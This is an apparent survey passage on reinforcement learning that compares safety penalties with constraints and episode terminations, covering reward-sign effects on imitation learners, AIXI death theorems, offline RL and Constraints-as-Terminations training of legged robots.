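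The same is nearly true when the limit is 0. Costs cannot be negative, so the measured cost is never below the limit and λ can only go up. The penalty therefore rises until the accidents stop, which may never happen.

When the limit is above 0, the multiplier, unlike a fixed penalty, adjusts to changes in the rewards. If the designer doubles all the rewards, a fixed penalty becomes half as strong relative to them, but the multiplier rises until the failure rate is back under the limit. The right penalty also varies widely between tasks. The Lagrangian method that Thomas and colleagues used for comparison adjusts its own multiplier, but it still had a coefficient to tune. They tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the best was 1,000 for two of the simulated bodies and 1 for the other two.

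Some constrained problems have no equivalent penalty. Suppose an agent can choose among three routes and is allowed to crash on at most 2 percent of trips.

| Route | Reward | Crash risk | Value with a penalty P per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 2% | 1 − 0.02P |
| Fast | 10 | 10% | 10 − 0.1P |

The middle route is the best single route within the limit, but no penalty makes it the best choice. The agent takes the fast route when P is below 100 and the slow one when P is above 100. An agent that may choose at random can do better than the middle route by taking the fast route on one trip in five and the slow one otherwise. It then earns 2 on average and crashes on exactly 2 percent of trips. The fast and slow routes are worth the same at P = 100, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to choose that mix. A learner that adjusts its multiplier may swing back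 and forth between the two routes, staying within the limit only on average over its training.

### When a constraint still contains a penalty

A designer who moves safety into a constraint must still choose what reward the agent gets when an accident ends the episode. *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) shows that this reward can determine which path the agent takes. On the paper's example board, the agent loses 1 point per step, and some squares can end the episode. The paper considers three paths, all of which satisfy a very loose constraint that allows the agent to die in up to 90 percent of episodes.

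| Reward on dying | Intended path | Reckless path | Cautious path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.8 | **−3** | −8 |
| −10 | **−4.8** | −11.75 | −8 |
| −100 | −13.8 | −90.5 | **−8** |

The bold figure in each row marks the path with the highest return. The figures imply death rates of 10 percent on the intended path, 87.5 percent on the reckless one and 0 on the cautious one. With a reward of 0 for dying, the agent takes the reckless path for the same reason it jumps off the cliff when the penalty is too small. With a reward of −100, it takes the cautious path, although the constraint would have allowed the shorter, intended one.

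Van Havermaet and colleagues conclude that the designer has to know the best policy in advance to pick the right reward, but in their own example, the implied death rates mean that any penalty between about 1 and 42 selects the intended path. A designer might well find a penalty in that range by trial and error on a small board, though this would be harder on a task where each attempt takes days.

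Their solution, an algorithm called MCPO, ignores the reward for dying. It builds on constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits how far the policy can change at each update to keep the expected cost under the limit throughout training. MCPO removes the last step of a fatal episode from the estimates that guide the policy, and it doesn't count the rewards missing after a death as zeros. The agent then optimises its performance on the episodes it survives, while the constraint alone controls how many it survives.

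In a continuous world with a dangerous lake, a death penalty of 500 led CPO to go mostly around the water, and a penalty of 5,000 made it avoid all risk. MCPO took a shorter path and performed equally well under both penalties. In a second world, where dying gave a reward of 0, CPO learned to take as much risk as it could. The experiments used ten runs per method, so the effect is unlikely to be luck. But the limits allowed the agent to die in 80 or 90 percent of episodes. The researchers chose such loose limits because they make the difference easiest to see. With a limit of 1 percent, a misplaced reward for dying could still make the agent too cautious, but it could not make the agent much more reckless.

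### Choosing between them

The case for constraints is that people can discuss an acceptable failure rate more easily than the size of a penalty. A regulator or customer can say that a failure on one trip in a million is acceptable, but nobody can say offhand whether a collision should score −50 or −5,000 when each metre of progress scores 0.1. Van Havermaet and colleagues add that a weighted sum of reward and risk can leave the learner stuck on a plateau, because the two goals interfere with each other.

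Defenders of penalties reply that a single number is simpler to optimise and works with any algorithm. Safety Gym gives them some support, since agents with a limit of 0 kept crashing while the penalised agent mostly stopped. That evidence is strongest for hazards that should never happen. If some risk is unavoidable or worth taking, as on the three routes above, the designer needs a way to specify how much risk to accept, and there may be no penalty size that does this.

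Practical methods often combine the two. Zhang and Guo start with a constrained problem whose limit is 0, and note that a cost that arrives only at the hazard gives the learner no warning. They train a classifier to predict the probability that an action will lead to a hazard, and subtract λ times that probability from the reward at every step. They then derive a minimum for λ, much as Thomas and colleagues do for C. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, a hazard 100 steps away, no risk at the start and a danger threshold of 50 percent, λ must exceed about 5.3. The proof assumes that risk rises in a straight line on the way to the hazard, which isn't true for a robot that trips without warning. On four simulated robots, the method performed about as well as SMBPO without needing a model of the robot's movements.

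Recent work has not settled the dispute. Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) still argue for penalties and report that their rule produces safe policies in continuous control tasks. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the cost limit and treat the task as a minimax problem, as in the formula with λ. Their agent learns from a fixed set of past data, so it has no accidents while learning. Researchers working with legged robots have also found a way to enforce constraints through terminations.

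A third group puts a safety filter between the agent and the world, which replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) points out that the filter can turn many different unsafe actions into the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward. The agent then can't learn from the reward that steering slightly too far towards a wall is closer to a good action than steering straight at it. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. The paper cites earlier experiments in which agents with this penalty often outperformed agents with a constant penalty or none, and a later study that found the same on real quadrotors. Because the filter already keeps the agent away from the hazard, this penalty does not have to outweigh anything the agent could gain there. It only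 has to indicate which way the agent should adjust its actions.

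## Imitation learners that seek or avoid the end of an episode

A designer who writes a reward by hand knows whether an ordinary step earns or loses points. When an agent instead infers its reward from demonstrations or people's preferences, the sign can be wrong without anyone noticing. The sign affects whether the agent seeks or avoids the end of an episode, because it gets no reward afterward. It avoids endings if it expects a positive return from continuing, and seeks them if it expects a negative one.

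### What a constant does to the best policy

At γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 0.1 points per step forever has a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10, and an agent that loses 0.1 points per step forever has a return of −10. Entering a hazard that ends the episode with a penalty of 5 makes the first agent 15 points worse off and the second 5 points better off. The second agent benefits for the same reason that jumping was the best policy in one version of Cliff Walking.

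The two agents' rewards differ only by a constant of 0.2 per step. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. If the episode ends after T steps, the constant adds only c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). With c = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, an endless episode gains 20 points and a ten-step episode gains 1.9. A positive constant therefore rewards longer episodes, and a negative one penalises them. This is why ending the episode when a legged robot falls deters it from falling only if its rewards are positive.

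*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is a score for each state. In a continuing, discounted task, this never changes which policies are best. If episodes can end, a term is left over at the last step, and the standard fix is to set Φ to 0 at every terminal state.

A constant bonus corresponds to a constant Φ, so setting Φ to 0 at the end changes the final bonus. If the bonus is 0.2 per step, the last step must give a bonus of 20, the amount the agent would have collected in bonuses by continuing forever. Entering the hazard is then worth 15 and continuing is worth 10, so the agent still gains 5 by entering, as it did before the bonus.

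### An idealised agent that can die

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of the same result for AIXI, an agent that theorists use as a model of general intelligence but that no computer can run. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected return.

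Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1, say 0.9. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where death means it makes no more observations and takes no more actions. They show that this is equivalent to a 10 percent chance of entering an absorbing state with a reward of 0, so death adds nothing to the expected return.

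Their next two theorems concern an agent that already knows its true environment. An action that leads to certain death is worth 0. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids death as long as another action is worth more. If every reward is negative, all other actions are worth less than 0, so the agent chooses death. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

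*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The safe action earns 1 point. The risky action earns 2 points, but half the time the agent dies before it receives them. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 points from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent should then take the risk.

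AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, and surviving leads it to underestimate the risk of death. Its hypotheses include the true, risky environment and a copy in which death is impossible. Suppose it starts with equal belief in each, and the true risk is 10 percent per step. Each step it survives is slightly more likely in the safe copy, so after 20 steps the odds favour the safe copy by about 8 to 1. About 12 of 100 such agents would survive that long, and all 12 would have become more confident that death is impossible. Only the agent's own death could count as evidence for the risky environment, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk along the path it is taking shrinks to 0, whatever the true risk.

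This applies only to risks the agent takes. If a cliff is deadly and the agent never jumps, its experience fits both hypotheses equally well, and it can keep believing a jump would kill it. Ordinary learners can learn from a fatal step because the training software restarts them afterward and keeps the record of it.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, since an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it threatened anyone. They concede that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk. Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability in the theorems represents a real chance of death. They know of no strong argument that it does, and it may only mean that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. This dispute doesn't affect the argument from the sign of the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the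 episode actually ends and the software sets the future value to 0.

### Rewards that come from a classifier

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains an agent on recordings of an expert without access to the expert's reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets more reward when D is higher, so it learns to behave like the expert. Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward.

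| Reward | Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative | log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Neutral | log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give more reward for behaviour that resembles the expert's, but they give different rewards for the same discriminator output. With an untrained discriminator that always outputs 0.5, continuing forever at γ = 0.99 gives a discounted return of 69 under the positive formula and −69 under the negative one. The agent therefore has a strong reason to prolong its episodes under the positive formula, or end them under the negative one, before it has learned anything from the expert.

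Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, trace this problem to the reward of 0 that these methods implicitly assign to absorbing states. In their example, the expert moves through two ordinary states to a goal. An imitator that goes back from the second state to the first once before finishing repeats the first move and gets the reward for it again.

Suppose a discriminator is trained to tell these two paths apart. The first move makes up half of both paths, so D is 0.5 and the positive reward is 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's path and a quarter of the imitator's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The move back never appears in the expert's path, so its reward is 0. At γ = 0.99, the direct path has a return of 1.78 and the path with the loop has a return of 2.44. The direct path would have the higher return only if the first move's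 reward were less than about 2 percent of the last move's, or if γ were below about 0.73.

The same bias can make an imitator look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on the one-legged robot Hopper using the positive formula, a discriminator that always output 0.5, and no demonstrations. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent that had directly copied the expert's actions. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so an agent given any constant positive reward learns to stay up. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned much from the expert.

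Negative rewards encourage the agent to end the episode and cannot reproduce a bonus for staying upright. The neutral formula does not always solve the problem either. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, so D is low for most of what the agent does and most of its rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end the episode early at this stage instead of imitating the expert.

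### Learning what an ending is worth

Their solution, an algorithm called DAC, uses the discriminator to learn the reward for an ending. DAC adds an absorbing state to the end of every expert and agent recording that reached a terminal state. An extra input marks the absorbing state, and all its other inputs are 0. If the expert's episodes end at a goal, the absorbing state appears in the expert's data and the discriminator can reward it. If only the agent's episodes end, because the agent falls and the expert doesn't, the absorbing state gets a low reward.

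An ending then adds γr/(1 − γ) to the return, where r is the learned reward for one step in the absorbing state. At γ = 0.99, this is 99 times r. Kostrikov and colleagues found that using this formula directly made training much less stable, so they learned the total through ordinary value function updates.

The DAC experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. People in virtual-reality headsets provided 600 demonstrations. With the positive formula and no special treatment of endings, the agent completely failed to learn the tasks, whereas DAC learned them quickly. But success was the only ending that mattered in these tasks. DAC uses the same absorbing state for every ending, so an agent that dies in lava can collect the reward the discriminator learned from experts who reached the goal.

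Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested this on five gridworlds. Episodes can end only in success in Empty, where the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey, where it first has to unlock a door. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, and the agent should open the red one first. In DistShift, the agent crosses a room with lava near the walls, and touching the lava or the goal ends the episode. The success rates, in percent, were as follows.

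| Method | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Negative, D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| DAC | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The agents with positive rewards kept going until the time limit. The agents with negative rewards and an untrained discriminator learned nothing from the expert, but still reached the goal in every Empty episode and in 65 percent of DistShift episodes, because their rewards favored ending the episode. Jena and colleagues observed that such an agent in GoToDoor goes to the nearest door, which is red one time in four.

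They also explain why a neutral reward removes the incentive to loop. Suppose the agent is one move from the goal and a perfect discriminator gives R for an expert move and 0 for any other. Finishing earns R. Alternating forever between wrong and right moves earns γR/(1 − γ²), which is about 50R at γ = 0.99 and exceeds R for any γ above about 0.62. If a wrong move earns −R instead of 0, each right move recovers only a discounted part of the loss from the wrong move before it. Alternating is then worth −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is always better.

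The positive formula clearly failed, but the neutral formula's lead over the negative one is less certain. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, so the gap in the lava room is about 7 episodes out of 60. The DAC result is also hard to interpret. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of DAC with a different learning algorithm, and it fell short even on DoorKey, which has no bad endings. They also tested only tasks in which the agent should finish quickly. The early negative bias that Kostrikov and colleagues described would do more harm on a task such as Hopper, where the agent should keep going.

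### A test with three states

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned Kostrikov and colleagues' example into a quick test for imitation learners. The agent can alternate between two states until the episode reaches its ten-step limit, or move to a third state and end it. Each step earns 1 point in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and loses 1 point in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. A learner biased towards staying or leaving does well in one version and badly in the other.

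Three implementations of GAIL all showed such a bias, though not in the same direction. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and scored worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. Someone who tried only one implementation on one task could conclude that GAIL works perfectly or that it doesn't work at all.

Freire and colleagues also tested a learner that infers the reward from comparisons between pairs of recorded segments. Its performance ranged from random to expert level across runs. Every step in this test has the same reward and all the segments had the same length, so their total rewards were equal and comparing them gave the learner no information. It kept the reward function its network happened to start with, so whether it stayed or left depended on chance.

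*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that adding a constant to the learned scores doesn't change how well they explain people's preferences. Preference data therefore can't determine the constant, even though it can determine whether the agent should end its episodes. To address this, the paper extends finished episodes with steps in an absorbing state whose reward is fixed at 0. These steps give the learner a reference point, and in the paper's experiments they brought the highest learned score closer to 0.

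A human supervisor who stops a robot can introduce a similar bias. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies agents that start from an existing policy and learn from an expert's emergency stops. When the software recorded each stop as a termination, the agent learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate at the task fell sharply. This happened even when the reward learned from interventions was always 0, because a stop also cut off all the other reward the agent could have collected. The paper instead records stops as truncations, so only the reward learned from interventions discourages them, and the designer can balance the size of that reward against the task.

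### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

In the cases so far, a wrong reward or a badly handled ending spoiled the agent's behaviour. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the way episodes end in the data can also make up for a wrong reward. Offline learners use only recorded episodes, and many of their algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that could lead outside the recorded data.

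Li and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a gridworld with a key worth 1 point and lava worth −1. Recordings that touched the lava stopped there, while the others ran to the end of the episode. The key was an absorbing state, so recordings that reached it counted as continuing forever. They then replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with their negatives. The offline learner found the same successful policy in all three cases, while an agent that copied the recorded actions failed.

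As a simplified example, suppose a full episode lasts ten steps, and a pessimistic learner assumes the worst possible reward, −1, for every step missing from a recording. If all recorded rewards are 0, a recording that stops at the lava after four steps is worth −6, and a complete one is worth 0. If the designer reverses the signs by mistake, so that the lava gives a reward of 1 and the key −1, the recording that stops at the lava is worth −5 and the complete one −1. The learner still avoids the lava, because it counts each missing step as −1 instead of the usual 0.

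The effect also appeared on larger tasks. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. In most of the data for Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot, longer recordings had higher true scores because a fall ended the episode. Two strongly pessimistic algorithms generally learned to walk well from such data even with wrong rewards, and in a few cases did better than with the true reward. However, the researchers removed the final transition of each fall from the data before training on wrong rewards. If they had kept it as an ordinary termination worth 0, the reversed rewards could have made falling attractive.

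A designer can't rely on this effect, because it needs both a pessimistic algorithm and recordings that happen to favour the right behaviour. Every recording in the HalfCheetah data lasts 1,000 steps, so length carries no information about quality. Agents trained on this data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents that copied it. On Hopper and Walker2d data from many policies, wrong rewards generally led to worse results than the true reward, since there were many ways to survive without walking well. CQL, a popular algorithm, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on all the Walker2d data.

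The way a designer labels successful endings can also change what an agent learns. In one set of robot-arm tasks, recordings of successes were short, while recordings of failures ran to the 500-step time limit. Li and colleagues marked each success as a true ending, which counted as lasting forever. Without that mark, a pessimistic learner could have treated the successes as incomplete recordings and learned to imitate the failures.

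Li and colleagues recommend routinely training offline agents on wrong rewards to check how much of a good score comes from the data alone. They also warn that the data can bias agents against the behaviour the designer wants. In that case, even the correct reward may not produce that behaviour, and relabelling the recordings with a different reward will not easily fix the problem.

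## Legged robots: ending the episode instead of subtracting points

The Hopper and Walker2d recordings favoured good walking because the simulator ended each episode when the robot fell. Designers of simulated walkers commonly use this rule because it deters falls and saves training time. A robot that falls loses the reward it would have earned by walking on, so ending the episode works as a penalty as long as that reward is positive. If an untrained robot falls after 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode and can't get up, it spends the other 950 steps on the floor. Ending the episode at the fall frees those steps for 19 more attempts of the same length.

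Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, tested ending the episode when the robot falls. They used Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, three simulated bodies that have to move forward as fast as possible, and removed the usual bonus for staying upright from the training reward so that it could not explain the result. Two versions of TD3, a standard off-policy algorithm, learned to walk only with this rule.

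Ending the episode at a fall means the robot never practises anything that comes after it, such as getting up. Sun and colleagues accept this because an ideal policy never breaks the constraint. A robot that somebody might push over needs separate training in getting up.

### The early-terminated decision process

Sun and colleagues call a rule against falling a loose constraint, because the fastest walker would stay upright anyway. A rule against entering lava is a tight constraint when the lava lies between the agent and its goal, because the best policy would otherwise walk straight through. To handle both kinds, they turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, the early-terminated Markov decision process (ET-MDP), which tracks the agent's total cost. The agent gets its normal rewards until the total exceeds a limit C, then enters an absorbing state and receives an ending reward,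 r_e.

Sun and colleagues prove that if r_e is low enough, the best policy in this new process is also the best policy that respects the limit. The proof is short. A policy that stays within the limit never triggers the ending, so its return is the same in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit at step h collects its rewards up to that step, plus r_e. The ending reward therefore has to satisfy:

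r_e < (best return within the limit) − (most reward the agent can collect up to a violation)

Suppose a safe route earns 1 point per step for ten steps, and a shortcut through lava earns 15 points in four steps before the episode ends. The safe route totals 10 points, so the ending reward r_e must be below −5 for the shortcut to score lower. If the shortcut earned only 6 points, an ending reward of 0 would be enough.

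As with the penalties in the lava section, adding a bonus to every reward makes the condition easier to meet. Later work therefore often states the condition as requiring the minimum reward to be high enough.

Like the proofs in that section, this one assumes that an action always has the same result. In three navigation tasks, Sun and colleagues found that lower rewards for ending an episode led to fewer violations but also lower returns. They used −10 in their mazes and −1 elsewhere, so their agents also received a small penalty at termination.

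Ending episodes early can also reduce the reward an agent loses during training. If a board has 100 squares and 40 of them are lava that the agent can never leave, a learner that ends the episode at the lava has to learn only 61 states, the 60 safe squares and one absorbing state. Sun and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner without terminations loses at least 100/61, or about 1.6, times as much reward as one with them.

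But the same rule can keep the agent from exploring enough of the board. In a maze with lava on most sides, an agent that moves at random keeps dying near the start and rarely visits the squares near the goal. To address this, Sun and colleagues add a small recurrent network to TD3 that summarises the last few states, actions and rewards, which should help the agent apply what it has learned to squares it has not visited. They compared this version with three other learners in mazes 16 squares wide, where the agent had 32 steps to get from the centre to a goal on the right edge.

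| Learner | Successes, easy maze | Successes, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CPO | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ET-MDP with the recurrent network | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Much of this advantage may come from the network, which helped a great deal in a separate test when every episode started in the centre.

Three further tasks allowed some violations, such as 25 per episode in one Safety Gym task. To keep to such a budget properly, an agent has to observe how much of it is left. Sun and colleagues simply ended the episode at the first violation, and their agent still reached the best combination of high reward and few violations. On the driving task, it earned more reward than a version that tracked the budget. They also describe a case where this shortcut must fail. An agent starts inside a closed ring of hazards and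 is allowed to cross it once. If the first crossing ends the episode, the agent never learns what to do outside.

### Scaling down the future

A real robot has many limits that are less serious to break than a fall. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 such limits, including limits on the torque and speed of each joint. If every violation ended the episode, slightly exceeding a joint's torque limit would count as much as a collision.

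Their method, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), gives each step a termination probability δ that grows with the size of the violation:

δ = max over all limits i of [ pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1) ]

Here cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or 0 if it is within the limit. The number mᵢ is a moving average of the largest recent violation of that limit, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability the limit can cause. After each batch of training data, the algorithm updates the moving maximum:

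mᵢ ← τmᵢ + (1 − τ) × (largest violation of limit i in the batch)

The decay rate τ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly mᵢ changes.

The robot doesn't actually stop with probability δ. It keeps moving in the simulator, and the learner multiplies the current reward and everything after it by 1 − δ. With the one-step target from the first section, this gives:

target = (1 − δ) × [ r + γV(s′) ]

The training loop needs only a few extra lines. After collecting data as usual, the program computes δ for each step, multiplies that step's reward by 1 − δ, and stores δ in the field that normally holds a 1 for a termination and a 0 otherwise. It then runs the usual policy update, here with PPO, the most common on-policy algorithm in robot learning. (One sentence in the paper has the rewards multiplied by δ, which would erase the reward of every safe step. The printed algorithm has the correct factor.)

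For example, Solo-12's torque limit is 3 newton-metres (Nm). Suppose the largest recent violations were 2 Nm over the limit, p is 0.25, the step earns 1 point, γ is 0.99, and the next state is worth 100.

| Torque | Excess | δ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 Nm | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3.5 Nm | 0.5 Nm | 0.0625 | 93.75 |
| 5 Nm | 2 Nm | 0.25 | 75 |

The larger violation is four times the size of the smaller one and takes away four times as much of the robot's future reward. These losses compound when violations repeat. A robot that is 0.5 Nm over the limit at every step loses 6.25 percent of its remaining future reward each time, and its total return falls from 100 to about 13.

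The moving maximum makes the rule stricter as the robot improves. Once the largest violations have shrunk to 0.5 Nm, an excess of 0.5 Nm raises δ to 0.25 and takes away 25 points, four times as many as before. With a fixed scale, the signal would weaken as the violations shrank.

Chane-Sane and colleagues divide the limits into hard and soft. Hard limits have p = 1 and cover collisions of the knees or body and excessive force on the feet. All other limits are soft, with p rising from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot can explore early on and has to be more careful later. Even with a hard limit, the loss depends on the size of the violation. If the torque limit in the table were hard, the robot would lose 25 and 100 points for the two violations.

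*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that, because δ depends only on the worst violation, a robot already far over one limit does not raise its chance of termination by exceeding others by less. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies CaT to catching tumbling objects, treats this property as an advantage, because designers can add limits without retuning the old ones. If ten violations each independently carried a 10 percent chance of termination, the combined chance would be 65 percent, but under CaT it stays at 10 percent.

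### Why strict termination taught the robot nothing

Chane-Sane and colleagues first compared four methods in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs each. The penalty-based method, N-P3O, was their own reproduction of an earlier constrained algorithm. "Strict termination" removed all future reward at any violation, and "all limits hard" was CaT with p = 1 throughout.

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
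|---|---|---|
| Strict termination | 0 | – |
| All limits hard | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that strict termination may have failed because an untrained robot always violates some limit. Then δ is 1 at every time step and every target is 0. A violent kick and a nearly acceptable step get the same target, so the learner gets no signal about how to improve.

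The same reasoning can explain why making all limits hard also failed. With more than 60 limits, at least one is likely to be near its recent maximum at any moment. If δ is 0.8 at every step, a robot that earns 1 point per step has a return of only about 0.25, almost all of it from the next step or two. Under soft limits at their starting value, δ is at most 0.05, and even at 0.05 the same robot would have a return of about 16. It can therefore learn which movements earn reward before it has learned to respect the limits.

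This result does not contradict Sun and colleagues' success with strict terminations. Their hopper starts upright and their maze agent starts on a safe square, so even an untrained agent gets a few safe steps to learn from. The two studies also used different algorithms, because Chane-Sane and colleagues kept CaT's learner and changed only the formula for δ.

CaT clearly outperformed N-P3O in these runs, but this is a comparison with one reproduced method. The researchers also had to give N-P3O two of the gait requirements as rewards because it struggled to converge with them as constraints.

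### On the real robot

For the real Solo-12, the team trained new policies in simulation for about ten hours on one graphics processor, then copied them to the robot without further learning. A small onboard computer ran the policy 50 times per second. Cameras around the room tracked the robot's position, which the software used to look up the height of the surrounding ground. Each method had four trained policies, and each policy attempted each of four obstacles ten times, for a total of 40 attempts per obstacle.

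| Method | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaT, speed as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| CaT, speed as a constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| CaT, style limits always on | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

In the first version, the robot earned reward for moving at the commanded speed. It often stood still instead of climbing the stairs sideways, a mild form of the inaction trap, because standing still earned little but broke no limits. In the second version, missing the commanded speed was itself a violation, so standing still also reduced the robot's future reward. The robot climbed more often, but it also exceeded its torque limit more than three times as often. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect it was more likely to explore unsafe movements to meet the speed constraint.

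The third row covers style limits, such as keeping the body level and having two feet on the ground, which are meant to produce a natural gait. CaT normally switches them off on rough ground. A robot cannot stay level while climbing a platform as high as its own body, and the robot that still had to obey the limits on rough ground failed on most obstacles.

Other teams have since used CaT on different robots. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applies it to Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a legged robot that handles objects in simulated work on the Moon.

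### A direct test against penalties

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) ran a closer comparison on another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They trained policies that differed in how training handled the robot's physical limits, then measured how often the robot broke the limit it broke most.

| How the limits enter training | Violations | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaT-style terminations | 0.5% | 12 |
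| Penalties | 1.9% | 3 |
| Conventional reward with many terms | 13.3% | 12 |
| No limits | 53.4% | 12 |

Without limits, the robot exploited inaccuracies in the simulator, using movements that no real motor could produce. Penalties removed most violations of the limits. The penalised robot walked nearly as well as the one trained with terminations, but it used more energy, and its worst excess over the torque limit was about 14 times larger.

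The gap between 0.5 and 1.9 percent probably overstates the benefit of termination. Kordos and colleagues multiplied every violation by the same constant, although the limits have different units, and tried only three values, of which one produced a stable trot. CaT divides each violation by the recent maximum for that limit. Testing a penalty with the same scaling would show how much of the advantage comes from ending future reward and how much from putting the limits on a common scale.

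Kordos and colleagues also tested CaT's style limits and got different results from the original paper. In their simulations, the robot coped with harder terrain without any style limits. Switching the limits off only on rough ground did not help, although it had made a large difference on Solo-12 in the original paper. Kordos and colleagues used a different robot, and they wrote the switch themselves from the published description because the public CaT code doesn't include it.

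In their hardware trials, limits learned in simulation did not always hold on the real robot. One policy, trained with terminations but no energy penalty, broke its limits 0.9 percent of the time in simulation. On a real course with two raised platforms and a ramp, it broke them 14 percent of the time and failed all five attempts. A policy trained with the same limits and an energy penalty broke them 1.2 percent of the time and succeeded in four of five attempts. The first policy used a bounding gait and spent about a quarter of the time with no foot on the ground, so small timing errors could destabilize it. It had learned from the terminations to respect the limits only under the conditions it met in training, and Kordos and colleagues warn that CaT gives no formal safety guarantee when the robot is running.

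### What graded termination optimises

Chane-Sane and colleagues left open how to choose the termination probability in a more principled way. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* supplies some of the missing theory by showing that an agent trained with graded terminations is working on a constrained problem in which the limit applies to the probability of surviving until a random moment. "Surviving" here means getting through the imaginary terminations, whether or not the robot is damaged.

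Adding a constant to every reward favours survival here too. In the torque example, an extra point per step adds 100 to the return of a robot that never breaks the limit, but only about 13 if the robot is always slightly over it. The constant has the same role as the multiplier λ in the constrained problems of the lava section, and the designer can raise it until the agent survives as often as required.

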